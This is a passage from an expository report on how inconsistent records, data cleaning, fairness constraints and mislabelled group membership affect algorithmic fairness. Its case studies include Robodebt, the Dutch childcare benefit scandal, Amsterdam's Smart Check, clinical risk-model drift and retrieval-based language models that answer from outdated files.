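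Suppose a benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight. A student claims it for 13 fortnights while earning nothing, then stops claiming and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. The student's average income over the year is A$1,000 a fortnight, which would reduce the benefit by A$400. Applying that average to the first 13 fortnights produces a debt of A$5,200, although the student owes nothing. Averaging creates no false debt for a claimant who earned and reported A$1,000 every fortnight.

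Robodebt therefore raised false debts against people with irregular earnings, such as casual workers and students, even though both agencies' figures could be accurate. The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019. When the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. Robodebt was a fixed rule, not a model trained on data, but a model that used averaged income as a feature would have the same error, because the feature would be accurate only for people with steady earnings.

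In the Netherlands, a legal change made the tax office's nationality records inconsistent from one year to the next. The main source is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, an investigation by the data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. Until January 6, 2014, the population register listed any second nationality that a Dutch citizen held. Its successor lists only their Dutch nationality. The tax office copied its data from the register but did not remove the old entries. In May 2018 its system still listed more than 1.4 million people as dual nationals, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). Two Dutch citizens with the same second nationality could therefore have different files because one had entered the register later.

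The authority found that the benefits department had used these data unlawfully in three ways in its checks on childcare benefit, which about 583,000 households received. The department kept the second nationalities of Dutch applicants, which it did not need. It also used applicants' nationality for an indicator in a risk model that automatically selected applications for staff to check, and in investigations of organised fraud. The authority also found the indicator and the fraud investigations discriminatory because they distinguished between people by nationality without objective justification.

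News reports tended to merge these findings. NL Times wrote that the old dual-nationality entries affected people's chances of getting the benefit, but the authority's summary mentions only nationality, not second nationality, when describing the model's indicator. The evidence that anyone used the old entries concerns employees, who government auditors found had looked up applicants' nationality, and any second nationality, in fraud cases. The risk indicator would have been discriminatory even if every nationality record had been up to date.

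In July 2017, the Dutch tax office told the data protection authority that it held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants. In April 2019, the head of its benefits department admitted that its earlier statements were wrong or incomplete. The data protection authority later fined the tax office €2.75 million, as IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* reports.

### Learning the hospital instead of the illness

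Offices within one organisation can also record the same fact differently, and a model may learn which office made the record. Suppose 20% of the patients at each of two hospitals have a certain infection. Doctors at the first hospital code it whenever they suspect it, so 30% of patients there get the code, while doctors at the second code it only after a laboratory confirms it, so only 10% do. A model can predict these codes fairly well from the hospital alone. Deleting the hospital's name won't prevent this, because the brand of scanner, the format of a test result or the patient's postcode can reveal which hospital it was. If the second hospital serves a poorer district, the model will underestimate the risk of infection for poorer patients.

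John Zech, Marcus Badgeley and colleagues measured how strong this shortcut is in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018). They trained neural networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% were labelled as showing pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% were. A network identified which hospital an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia. The pneumonia model achieved 0.931 on new images from these two hospitals but only 0.815 on images from a third, in Indiana.

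The researchers also made the share of pneumonia cases in the data ten times higher for one hospital than for the other. The model's results then improved on images from those two hospitals but not on images from Indiana, which is strong evidence that the model was using the hospital as a clue. The study did not show how much of the original difference in pneumonia rates came from labelling habits and how much from sicker patients, and it did not compare racial or income groups.

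### Fairness that changes after deployment

Recording habits and populations also change over time. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* defines fairness drift as a change in a model's performance that differs between groups. This drift can happen without any change to the model.

One cause is a change in a group's base rate. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) analyses the case in which the share of positive members in a group changes, but the features of its positive and negative members do not. The group's true and false positive rates then stay the same, but its selection rate changes. In the retail chain's promotion model, the true and false positive rates for group B were 0.80 and 0.20, and 20% of the group were suited to the job. If that share rises to 35%, the group's selection rate rises from 0.32 to 0.41 and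 its impact ratio from 0.64 to 0.82, so the model now satisfies the four-fifths rule without having been changed. If the stores started to record lateness differently, however, the features would change, and the true and false positive rates could drift too.

A fall in the base rate explains most of the loss of precision in a tool that the US Veterans Health Administration uses nationwide. The tool scores more than five million patients on their risk of hospitalisation or death within 90 days. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examined the patients in the top tenth of scores. Precision, the share of this group who did die or go to hospital within 90 days, fell from 18.3% for scores calculated in 2016 to 14.3% for those in 2020, and the tool produced about 18,000 more false positives. The base rate, which is the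 same share among all patients, fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. Even if the tool had kept finding the same proportion of the patients who died or went to hospital (48.4%), the lower base rate would have reduced its precision to about 14.4%.

The tool's inputs also changed during the pandemic. Telephone and video appointments replaced many clinic visits, so a low number of office visits no longer meant what it had in 2016. But retraining the model without the inputs that had shifted most did not reduce the drift, which also suggests that a change in the base rate caused it. Kolla and colleagues did not break the results down by race or sex, so their study shows that the tool's performance fell but not whether it became less fair.

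Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, compared how models performed over time for different groups of patients. They trained models to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, using operations that veterans had in 2013, then tested them every quarter from 2014 to 2023. The study covered 1.74 million operations. The pneumonia model became less accurate for both Black and white patients, but the decline was faster for Black patients. In a second experiment, the researchers adjusted the models with recent data whenever overall calibration got worse. This improved the pneumonia model for both groups but did not close the gap that had opened between them.

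Updates had mixed effects on differences between women and men. Without updates, the pneumonia model's calibration deteriorated for men and stayed stable for women, which narrowed the gap between them. Updating mostly helped men, who had 91% of the operations, and left a larger gap than before. The accuracy gap between women and men also widened for all three models, which had been more accurate for women from the start. Updating almost eliminated this widening for readmission, reduced it for deaths and had no effect on it for pneumonia.

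Davis and colleagues describe their findings as exploratory. They built these models for research, basing them on a calculator that surgeons use, and did not try to separate changes in patients from changes in how hospitals kept records. Even so, a hospital that monitors only overall performance could miss a growing gap or widen one with an update. *KAISEN* (2026), which proposes a method for auditing clinical models, notes that most audit studies test a model at only one point in time.

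Property tax in Cook County, Illinois, shows the cause more clearly, because assessed values stay fixed while sale prices change. The county reassesses a third of its homes each year, so each home keeps its assessed value for three years. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) compared these values with sale prices. In the southern suburbs, the county had long assessed cheaper homes at a higher share of their price than expensive ones. Between 2017 and 2022, prices there nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. The bias against cheaper homes shrank by nearly a fifth while the 2017 values were still in use.

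The county then introduced a machine learning model one area at a time. In Chicago in 2021, it removed about half of the bias against cheaper homes, but in the southern suburbs in 2023, it had no detectable effect. Rising prices had already corrected part of the problem in the suburbs. Prices then stalled in the fastest-rising neighbourhoods just as the new values took effect, which left those values too high. Someone who studied only one of these areas would have misjudged the model.

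### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested its Smart Check model for bias more thoroughly than most cities do, but the bias still changed direction when the model went live. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to decide which welfare applications needed investigation, which caseworkers had decided until then. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 features, such as assets and earlier benefits, and the city excluded sex, age, nationality and postcode. Lighthouse Reports, which analysed the model with the city's help, found that it flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

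More than half of the training cases carried the label "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. The city admitted that the label left room for subjective judgement.

Amsterdam measured fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. It tested the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged cases, and the test had no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The caseworkers' own process was also biased, but against women and Dutch nationals.

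The city responded by reweighting the training data, so that some examples counted more than others. Among cases labelled as worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among the other cases it did the reverse. The gap between the nationalities almost disappeared. The difference between men and women, which the city had not tried to correct, remained, and the gap between parents and other applicants grew. Internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

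In mid-2023 the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. This time it wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. It also led to more investigations, although it was meant to reduce them, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding cases that deserved investigation. The project team wanted about another year of testing, but in late November 2023 the alderman Rutger Groot Wassink told the city council that he had decided to stop the pilot. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, although the project had shown that they were biased against women and Dutch nationals.

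Changes in the data could explain the reversal, but a general fall in base rates from the high level in the training data would have worked against non-Dutch applicants. The city measured the share of each group that was wrongly flagged. This share equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group that needs no investigation, so it changes with the base rate. Lighthouse Reports' figures for the first model imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch applicants in the data deserved investigation. If reweighting equalised the wrongly flagged shares at those base rates, the false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants must still have been about 1.3 times the Dutch rate. With very low base rates in both groups, the model would therefore have wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 1.3 times as often as Dutch applicants, but in the pilot it wrongly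 flagged Dutch applicants more often.

If the reversal was real, then something else must have changed. The applicants' features may have differed from those in the old investigations, or staff may have judged flagged cases differently once the results had consequences. Reweighting may have overcorrected for nationality in the new population, but that is a less obvious explanation for the reversal between men and women, because the city had not reweighted by sex.

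Chance could account for some of the gap. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A 22% higher rate for women would mean it wrongly flagged about 98 women and 80 men, and an unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. If it wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the same relative gap would arise by chance only about one time in thirty. The city also compared several groups, which made at least one chance gap more likely, and the earlier results came from a limited sample too. Lighthouse Reports gives no significance test. The pilot gave the city good reason to stop, but it doesn't establish that the model had acquired a lasting bias in the opposite direction.

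The city could not fully reproduce its own analysis either. When it re-ran parts of the work for Lighthouse Reports, it could not recreate the original split between training and test data, and some results for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain. The conclusions stayed substantially the same.

The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, the official public register entry for Smart Check, was last edited in September 2025 and is out of date. It marks the system as out of use but still states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and it does not mention the pilot's results.

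### Language models that retrieve old documents

A language model that used Amsterdam's register to answer questions could repeat that claim. Many organisations now connect language models to their own files through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches for passages related to a question and gives them to the model with the question.

Suppose the retail chain extended parental leave to part-timers in 2025, but its file store still contains the 2019 policy, which covered only full-timers. A part-timer who asks the language model about leave may get the old rule, because the 2019 policy discusses part-timers' exclusion at length and so closely matches the question. A full-timer gets the right answer from either version. If most part-timers are women, the outdated document mainly harms women, even though the model treats every user alike.

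Experiments have tested parts of this problem separately. In *Does RAG Introduce Unfairness in LLMs?* (2025), Xuyang Wu, Shuowei Li and colleagues asked several RAG systems questions that involved different demographic groups and found unfairness in both the retrieval and the answers. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025), Han Wang, Archiki Prasad and colleagues tested models on documents that support different valid answers, mixed with misinformation and irrelevant text. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from late 2024, gave exactly the right set of answers to only 32.6% of the questions, though newer models may well do better.

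Neither experiment tests whether an organisation's conflicting records produce worse answers for one group than for another, because Wu and colleagues did not vary the conflict between documents and Wang and colleagues did not compare groups. The chain could test this on its own files by asking the same questions on behalf of full-time and part-time staff, with and without the 2019 policy in the file store, and checking each answer against the current rules.

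## What data cleaning and statistical correction do to fairness

The retail chain can correct its language model's answers about parental leave by deleting the 2019 policy, because it knows which version is right. A developer cleaning thousands of personnel files seldom knows which entries are right, and instead applies general rules to find and replace suspicious ones, usually without checking any against the facts. These rules make mistakes of their own, which can also vary by group, so cleaning the data may not make a model fairer.

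### How routine cleaning affects groups differently

The simplest step is to delete every row with a missing value. Suppose the chain has 800 full-timers and 200 part-timers, and managers skipped the appraisals of a tenth of the full-timers and half of the part-timers. Deletion leaves 720 full-timers and 100 part-timers, so the part-timers' share of the training data falls from 20% to 12%.

Deleting incomplete records may also leave an unrepresentative sample. In *FairPrep*, Schelter, He and colleagues (2019) examined Adult, a widely used set of US census records for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Native country was missing four times as often for non-white people as for white people. Among people with complete records, 24% had high incomes, compared with 14% of those with incomplete records, so deletion makes high incomes look more common than they are. Deletion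 also doesn't help once a model is in use, because applicants with incomplete records still need a decision.

Filling each gap with the overall average keeps everyone in the data but can hurt the smaller group. Suppose the chain promotes assistants who score at least 65 on their appraisal, and half of the part-timers' scores are missing for reasons unrelated to their performance.

| | Full-timers | Part-timers |
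|---|---|---|
| Assistants | 900 | 100 |
| True average score | 60 | 70 |
| Truly score 65 or more | 270 | 60 |
| Scores missing | 0 | 50 |
| Promoted after average imputation | 270 | 30 |

The average recorded score is 60.5, because nearly all the recorded scores belong to full-timers. Every part-timer with a missing score receives this average and fails, although about 30 of the 50 should have passed. The true positive rate is 1.00 for full-timers and 0.50 for part-timers. Yet the selection rate is 30% in both groups, so an auditor who calculated only the impact ratio would get a perfect 1.00. If the part-timers' own average of 70 were used instead, all 50 would pass, including about 20 who should not.

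Outlier rules treat unusual values as probable mistakes. One common rule takes the range that contains the middle half of the values and flags anything more than 1.5 times its width beyond either end. If the middle half of the chain's staff work between 37 and 39 hours a week, the rule flags anyone below 34 or above 42, including every part-timer on 20 hours. Replacing those hours with the average makes a part-timer who sells well for their hours look like a full-timer with poor sales.

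Merging duplicates can do similar damage, because it carries the same risk of false merges as record linkage.

Software that corrects labels typically trains a model on the existing labels, then flips any that contradict the model's confident predictions. This works if the errors are scattered, but not if managers have marked almost all part-timers "not ready" regardless of merit. The software then treats the few part-timers marked "ready" as errors and flips their labels, so that every part-timer is marked "not ready".

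### What happened in 26,400 models

Guha, Khan and colleagues (2024) tested automated cleaning most directly, in *Automated Data Cleaning can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-Based Decision Making*. They used five public data sets: two from censuses, two about credit and one about heart disease. They compared groups by sex, race and age, and by some combinations of these traits, such as Black women with white men.

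The researchers first checked whether errors were more common in disadvantaged groups. Missing values were more common in these groups in four of six comparisons by a single trait and two of three by combined traits. Other types of error generally did not follow this pattern. The results for outliers depended on the detection rule, and in most comparisons the software flagged more labels as suspect in the privileged group.

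This could mean that these errors really are spread across groups, or that the software is worse at finding them in disadvantaged groups. A blank field is easy to recognise, but finding a wrong label requires a model of what the right one would be. Guha and colleagues suspect that current tools mainly catch the kinds of error that affect the majority, but they could not test this without knowing the true values.

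The researchers then trained and evaluated 26,400 models. For each combination of data set, model type and cleaning method, they compared 100 models trained on cleaned data with 100 trained on the original version. The table shows how often cleaning significantly changed the gap between groups defined by a single trait.

| Cleaning step | Measure | Gap narrowed | Gap widened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling missing values | Precision | 30.6% | 22.2% |
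| Filling missing values | True positive rate | 14.8% | 37.0% |
| Filling missing values | Selection rate | 24.1% | 36.1% |
| Replacing outliers | True positive rate | 3.7% | 48.7% |
| Flipping suspect labels | Precision | 33.3% | 47.6% |

Flipping suspect labels had the strongest effects. It narrowed the gap in true positive rates in 81% of comparisons but widened the gap in selection rates in more than 75%. Across all cleaning steps and fairness measures, cleaning was about twice as likely to worsen fairness as to improve it. It widened gaps in 25 to 32% of cases, depending on the type of model, narrowed them in 14 to 16%, and did neither in the rest.

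Cleaning usually did not reduce accuracy. Filling in missing values reduced it in only 13% of comparisons, and flipping labels improved it in more than 60%. Replacing outliers, however, reduced accuracy in nearly half of the comparisons, so the abstract's general statement that cleaning is unlikely to worsen accuracy does not hold for outliers. A team that judged its cleaning by accuracy alone would have approved many steps that widened a fairness gap.

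How filling in missing values affects fairness also depends on how the analyst defines the groups. When Guha and colleagues compared groups defined by combined traits, doing so narrowed the difference in precision in 51.9% of comparisons and widened it in 5.6%. The difference in true positive rates narrowed slightly more often than it widened.

Choosing the cleaning method carefully could avoid much of the harm. The study covered 60 combinations of data set, trait, error type and fairness measure. For 53 of them, at least one cleaning method did not worsen fairness, and for 30, at least one improved it. Only 17 had a method that improved both fairness and accuracy. Developers don't know in advance which method will work, and to find it they need reliable data on group membership and must decide which fairness measure matters.

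The main limitation is that nobody had a verified clean version of the data. In the tests of missing values, Guha and colleagues trained the "uncleaned" models on data without the incomplete rows, so the results compare imputation with deletion, not with the true values. They also never corrected the labels in the test data, so the 81% figure describes fairness according to the recorded labels. The real gap could differ if those labels were biased.

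The percentages count all statistically significant changes, whatever their size, and comparisons that share a data set are not independent. The data sets were also mostly American, and they could not be used to study two offices with different definitions, such as the northern and southern stores with their different rules on lateness.

### Experiments with deliberate errors

Researchers can get around the lack of clean data by damaging a complete data set themselves. In *Impact of Imputation Strategies on Fairness in Machine Learning*, Caton, Malisetty and Haas (2022) deleted 1, 5 or 10% of the values from randomly chosen columns in three data sets, then tried nine ways to fill the gaps. Across 208,800 results, the choice of method significantly affected every measure of fairness and accuracy, while the percentage deleted had no significant effect on most of them. No method was fairest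 for every type of model. With so many results, even a small difference can be statistically significant. Because the deletions were random, the study also did not test group-dependent gaps, which matter most in organisational data.

Imputation doesn't always change fairness. Schelter and colleagues compared deleting incomplete rows in the Adult dataset with filling in the missing values, and found that the choice did not significantly change the impact ratio between white and non-white people. The models classified the filled records more accurately than the complete ones, probably because more of the filled records belonged to people with low incomes, who were easier to classify. Only 2,399 of the 32,561 records had missing values, which limited how much either method could alter the model.

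More recent experiments use errors that follow a pattern. In *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a program to find the errors that most damage a model, such as missing wages for people in one occupation. Missing values in fewer than 10% of the rows of a single column reduced the AUC by more than 0.05 for most of the cleaning methods they tested. Wrong labels did more damage, and with errors in 15% of the rows of the Adult dataset, the AUC fell below 0.6 for every cleaning method, not far above chance.

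These are worst cases by design, so they show how badly cleaning can fail, not how often it does. But real gaps follow patterns. Zhu and colleagues studied 398 public census tables. In 91% of the columns with gaps, they could predict very accurately from the other columns which values were missing. Some of these blanks may be legitimate, like a child's occupation. They scored the cleaning methods on accuracy, not fairness.

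Maurino (2025), in *How Data Quality Affects Machine Learning Models for Credit Risk Assessment*, also measured only accuracy. He added wrong labels, duplicates, outliers and other errors to training data from 32,581 loans and tested ten types of model. Some errors raised a model's F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate, by up to 17%. Because adding errors can raise a performance score, a higher score after cleaning is weak evidence that the data became more correct.

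### More data or better data

Organisations that can't trust automated cleaning have other ways to reduce a gap between groups. One is to collect more data, but this only helps with some causes of the gap. Chen, Johansson and Sontag, in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018), divide a model's error for each group into three parts, using narrower meanings of "bias" and "noise" than usual:

- Bias is error from a model too simple to capture a group's pattern, such as a straight line fitted to a curve.
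- Variance is error from having too few examples, so that a different sample of the same people would have produced different predictions.
- Noise is error that remains even for the best possible model, because the features don't contain enough information about the outcome.

The gap between groups 0 and 1 is then

gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|,

where N, B and V are each group's error from noise, bias and variance. A more flexible model can reduce bias, more examples can reduce variance, and better features can reduce noise. If noise differs between the groups, no model can close the gap without new information, except by making worse predictions than necessary for somebody. The separate credit models for minority applicants failed to close the accuracy gap for this reason.

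The three parts can also offset one another. Suppose group 0 has an error of 0.10 from noise and 0.05 from variance, while group 1 has an error of 0.15 from noise alone. Both groups have a total error of 0.15, so the gap is zero. Collecting more examples from group 0 removes its variance and opens a gap of 0.05, although nobody in group 1 is worse off. An organisation that looks only at the gap would reject this improvement.

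When Chen and colleagues increased the training data from the Adult dataset from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the gap between women and men in false negative rates (the share of high earners the model missed) fell by 40%. They estimated from the trend that unlimited data of the same kind would still leave gaps of about 0.04 in false negative rates and 0.08 in false positive rates. They also looked for occupations with especially large gaps, to find out where better features might help. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of the women with high incomes but only 16% of the men. In other occupations, it missed 54% of the women with high incomes and 46% of the men. One explanation is that "manager" covers jobs with very different pay, and the other features distinguish these jobs better for men than for women. If so, a more detailed job category could reduce the gap.

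Chen and colleagues explicitly exclude biased labels from their analysis. If the labels are biased, the gap a team measures could shrink as its data grows while the real gap stays the same.

### Reweighting and relabelling

If an organisation knows how its labels are biased, it can try to reverse the effect by giving some examples more weight in training. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, calculate the weight needed when the labels for one group are right and recorders miss a share m of the other group's true positives at random. If both groups have the same base rate b, each recorded positive in the second group should receive a weight of

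weight = [1 − b(1 − m)] / [(1 − m)(1 − b)].

Suppose 40% of men and 40% of women are ready for promotion, but managers overlook half of the women who are. The files then show 20% of women as ready. Giving each of those women's records a weight of 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.67, restores the true ratio of 40 ready women to 60 who are not. The employer can estimate the share of ready women overlooked by comparing the recorded rates for women and men, but only if equal shares of both groups are ready. If the files were correct and only 20% of women were ready, the same calculation would introduce a bias.

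Reweighting can also fail when two errors in the data cancel out. The following example adapts one from Blum and Stangl to the chain. Of 400 women, 100 are ready for promotion, the same share as among men. The chain has lost the files of 200 of the 300 women who are not ready, and managers have marked half of the ready women as "not ready". The remaining files show 50 ready women out of 200, or 25%, which matches the men. Reweighting therefore changes nothing, and half of the ready women keep the wrong label.

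The stress test by Zhu and colleagues included reweighing, a common method that weights records so that the positive label is equally frequent in every group. When a tenth of the Adult records had deliberately harmful label errors, an ordinary model had a gap of 0.22 in true positive rates, and reweighing increased it to 0.49. Another method reduced the gap to 0.01, but its F1 score was also 0.01 because it correctly identified almost nobody in either group. A method built for wrong labels did better, with a gap of 0.06, but its F1 score was 0.20, compared with 0.32 for the ordinary model. These results, and the opposite bias that followed Amsterdam's reweighting, are good reasons to check a reweighted model on new cases before relying on it.

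Relabelling methods such as *GFLC* (Sulaiman and Roy, 2025) change the labels themselves. GFLC uses a model's confidence in each label and the labels of similar people, and favours corrections that make positive labels equally common in each group. Sulaiman and Roy report a better balance between accuracy and equal selection rates than with an earlier method, especially when many labels are wrong. But making positive labels equally common corrects the data only if the groups' true rates are equal. Replacing the health label had firmer support because clinical records provided separate evidence of who was ill.

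### When a fairness constraint recovers the right model

A fairness constraint changes training by limiting the developer to models that treat groups equally by some measure. The developer then chooses the one that best predicts the labels. Blum and Stangl prove that this can recover the model that correct labels would have produced, even when the training labels are biased.

Suppose again that men's labels are right and that managers overlook 60% of the ready women at random. Suppose also that the best prediction a person's file allows is wrong for 10% of people in each group. Of the women the best model would select, 90% are ready, but managers recorded only 40% of those as ready, so only 36% have a positive label. An unconstrained model therefore makes fewer apparent errors by rejecting all of these women.

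If the model must have equal true positive rates for men and women, it can't reject every woman without also rejecting every man, because rejecting every woman would give women a rate of zero. The men's labels are correct, so rejecting every man would add an error for each man who is ready. The constraint works because managers overlooked women at random. The women recorded as ready are therefore a representative sample of all ready women, and the true positive rate calculated from the files is accurate even though many labels are wrong.

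With unlimited data, the constrained model is the right one if

(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r[(1 − e)(1 − 2m) − e] > 0.

If women are 30% of the staff, the left side is 0.56 − 0.084 = 0.476, so the method succeeds. If they are 80%, as they might be in some shops, it is 0.16 − 0.224 = −0.064. The constrained model then rejects everyone, because too few men have correct labels to outweigh the women's wrong ones. When the disadvantaged group makes up at most a third of the data and e is below a quarter, the method works as long as the managers don't overlook every ready woman.

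The proof also requires the best model to select the same share of each group and make errors at the same rate in both, which implies equal base rates. Blum and Stangl acknowledge that this won't always be realistic. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other constraints and kinds of data, but still requires the best model on correct data to satisfy the constraint.

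Choosing a different constraint can undo the benefit. If the developer also requires equal false positive rates, the right model fails because it selects ready women whom managers overlooked, and they count as false positives in the files. A requirement of equal selection rates also rules out the right model if some ready women's files are missing. When half of each group is ready but half of the ready women have no file, the right model selects a third of the women on file and half of the men.

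### When a constraint does harm

*Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) reaches a much less favourable result because it assumes that label errors go in both directions. Suppose groups A and B are identical, half of each is suited to a job, and A's labels are correct. In B, 30% of suited people are labelled unsuited and 30% of unsuited people are labelled suited. Only 70% of the people labelled suited in B are then actually suited.

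Suppose a model selects a share t of suited people and a share u of unsuited people. If the model cannot use group membership, t and u are the same in both groups. The true positive rate calculated from the files is then t in group A and 0.7t + 0.3u in group B. These are equal only when t = u, so requiring equal rates forces the model to select suited and unsuited people at the same rate, which makes it useless. A model with separate rules for each group could avoid this. But even if it could identify every suited person, it would lose the least accuracy by rejecting 30% of the suited people in group A, whose labels were all correct.

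Wang and colleagues confirmed the harm on the Adult dataset by flipping 30% of women's labels at random. After they required roughly equal true positive rates, the model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 73.0% for men and from 91.6% to 88.3% for women. The false positive rate for men rose from 46.8% to 84.3%.

A fairness constraint can also make a model look fair when it isn't. In one of their examples, a model selects half of the people labelled positive in each group. But one group has wrong labels, and the model actually selects two-thirds of the suited people in that group, compared with half in the group with correct labels.

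In their formula, the hidden gap grows with the difference in error rates between the groups. The formula assumes that the model's predictions carry no information about the true label beyond what the recorded label contains, which is hard to accept when the features are also informative. If 50 of 100 women are ready, managers overlook 25 of those 50 at random, and a model selects exactly the 50 who are ready, the formula gives a true positive rate of 0.67 for these women, when it is actually 1. The general warning doesn't depend on the formula, but the size of the gap the formula predicts shouldn't be taken as a measurement.

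The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because their results depend on whether the errors go in one direction or both and on whether the model may use group membership. Managers who overlook ready women at random come close to the case where the constraint helps, while careless data entry in one office is closer to the case where it does harm. If managers overlook some kinds of women more than others, such as those with career breaks, neither paper's assumptions about the errors fit.

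Wang and colleagues also propose estimating each group's error rates and using them to correct both the training objective and the constraint. This improved accuracy and fairness in their experiments. An organisation with only one manager's verdict on each file would struggle to use the method safely, because it couldn't tell from the files alone how many people the managers had misjudged.

### Correcting records at the source

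Each of these corrections requires knowledge of how the errors arose, and the people who keep the records are best placed to supply it. The chain could store each assistant's arrival time instead of recording lateness under conflicting definitions. Developers could then apply one threshold to all forty stores, and change it later without losing information. When an appraisal is missing, managers could record whether it was not yet due, they had skipped it, or the assistant was about to leave.

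Some evidence suggests that it is worth recording why values are missing. In the experiments by Guha and colleagues, filling missing categorical values with a separate "missing" value improved fairness in 35 cases, compared with 18 for other methods, probably because it let the model treat people with missing values differently. One of their census data sets came with a datasheet, a document that describes how a data set was made and what its fields mean. According to the datasheet, occupation is blank for people under 18 because the question does not apply to them. Without the datasheet, a developer might have filled those blanks with the most common adult occupation.

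Documentation can be wrong. In one of the credit data sets, the official description implies that more than 96% of the applicants were foreign workers. Guha and colleagues thought this was probably a mistake and removed the feature. An organisation can still ask the employees who created a field what its codes mean, if it does so before they leave.

Adopting new definitions also makes records inconsistent between years, unless the organisation can convert the old ones. The chain would need to record the date each shop switched and test whether a model trained on older files still works for each group.

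There is still little direct evidence of how much such changes improve fairness. Guha, Caton, Zhu and their colleagues all altered entries in finished data sets, so their experiments do not test a change in how people record facts. The chain could test this itself by introducing the new rules in twenty randomly chosen stores. It could then train one model on the records from those stores and another on the records from the rest, and compare both models' errors for each group on cases that independent reviewers have judged.

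## Measuring unfairness when group data are incomplete or wrong

To compare a model's errors for different groups, the retail chain has to know who belongs to which group, and its personnel files may not contain that information. Payroll usually records sex, but questions about ethnicity and disability are often optional. Some staff leave them blank, and some managers then guess the answers. An employer that asks about ethnicity only after hiring someone has no ethnicity data on the applicants it rejected, so it can't calculate selection rates by ethnicity.

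The same person can also be recorded in different groups in different systems. An employee who becomes disabled may tell the occupational health service but never update a form they filled in five years earlier. If one system records origin as nationality and another as country of birth, a British citizen born in India is counted in the majority in the first and in a minority in the second. People may also disguise their survey answers because they fear disclosure or discrimination, as Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups*.

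Official categories change too. In March 2024 the US Office of Management and Budget, which sets the categories for federal statistics, merged its separate questions on race and Hispanic ethnicity and added a category for people of Middle Eastern or North African origin, whom the 1997 standards had counted as white. Agencies had until March 2029 to comply. In September 2025 the office extended the deadline by six months, and that December its chief statistician said it was reviewing the standards.

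Adding a category can change the result of a fairness test without changing any decisions. Suppose an employer has 1,000 applicants recorded as white, of whom 200 are of Middle Eastern or North African origin. It selects 30% of those 200 and 60% of the other 800, so the recorded rate for white applicants is 54%. If it selects 45% of Black applicants, their impact ratio is 0.83. If Middle Eastern or North African applicants are then recorded separately, the rate for white applicants rises to 60%, the ratio for Black applicants falls to 0.75, and the ratio for Middle Eastern or North African applicants is 0.50.

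### How wrong group records change the impact ratio

Suppose groups A and B are the same size and have true selection rates of 60% and 42%. The impact ratio is 0.70, well below four-fifths. Now suppose that a fifth of the people recorded in each group really belong to the other, and that these errors have nothing to do with who was selected. The recorded rates are

A: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 42% = 56.4%

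B: 0.8 × 42% + 0.2 × 60% = 45.6%

Errors in group records can make a gap in selection rates look smaller than it is. If a share e of each of two recorded groups belongs in the other, and the errors are unrelated to who is selected, the recorded gap is (1 − 2e) times the true gap. For example, if e is 0.2, a true gap of 18 percentage points is recorded as 10.8. An employer with this recorded gap and a recorded impact ratio (the lower selection rate divided by the higher) of 0.81 passes the four-fifths rule, which has a threshold of 0.8, even though its true ratio is about 0.70.

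Errors that depend on the outcome can have the opposite effect. Suppose the chain promotes 60 of 100 majority assistants and 48 of 100 minority assistants, for an impact ratio of 0.80. Nobody asked the assistants their ethnicity, so a clerk at head office guesses it. The clerk guesses correctly for almost everyone but, expecting supervisors to be from the majority, records a quarter of the promoted minority assistants as majority.

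| | Majority | Minority | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True promotions | 60 of 100 (60%) | 48 of 100 (48%) | 0.80 |
| Recorded promotions | 72 of 112 (64%) | 36 of 88 (41%) | 0.64 |

The clerk's 12 mistakes make the disparity look much worse than it is. If the clerk had instead misplaced 12 minority assistants who were not promoted, the recorded rates would be 54% and 55%, and the disparity would almost disappear. An auditor therefore has to find out both how common the errors are and how they relate to the outcome.

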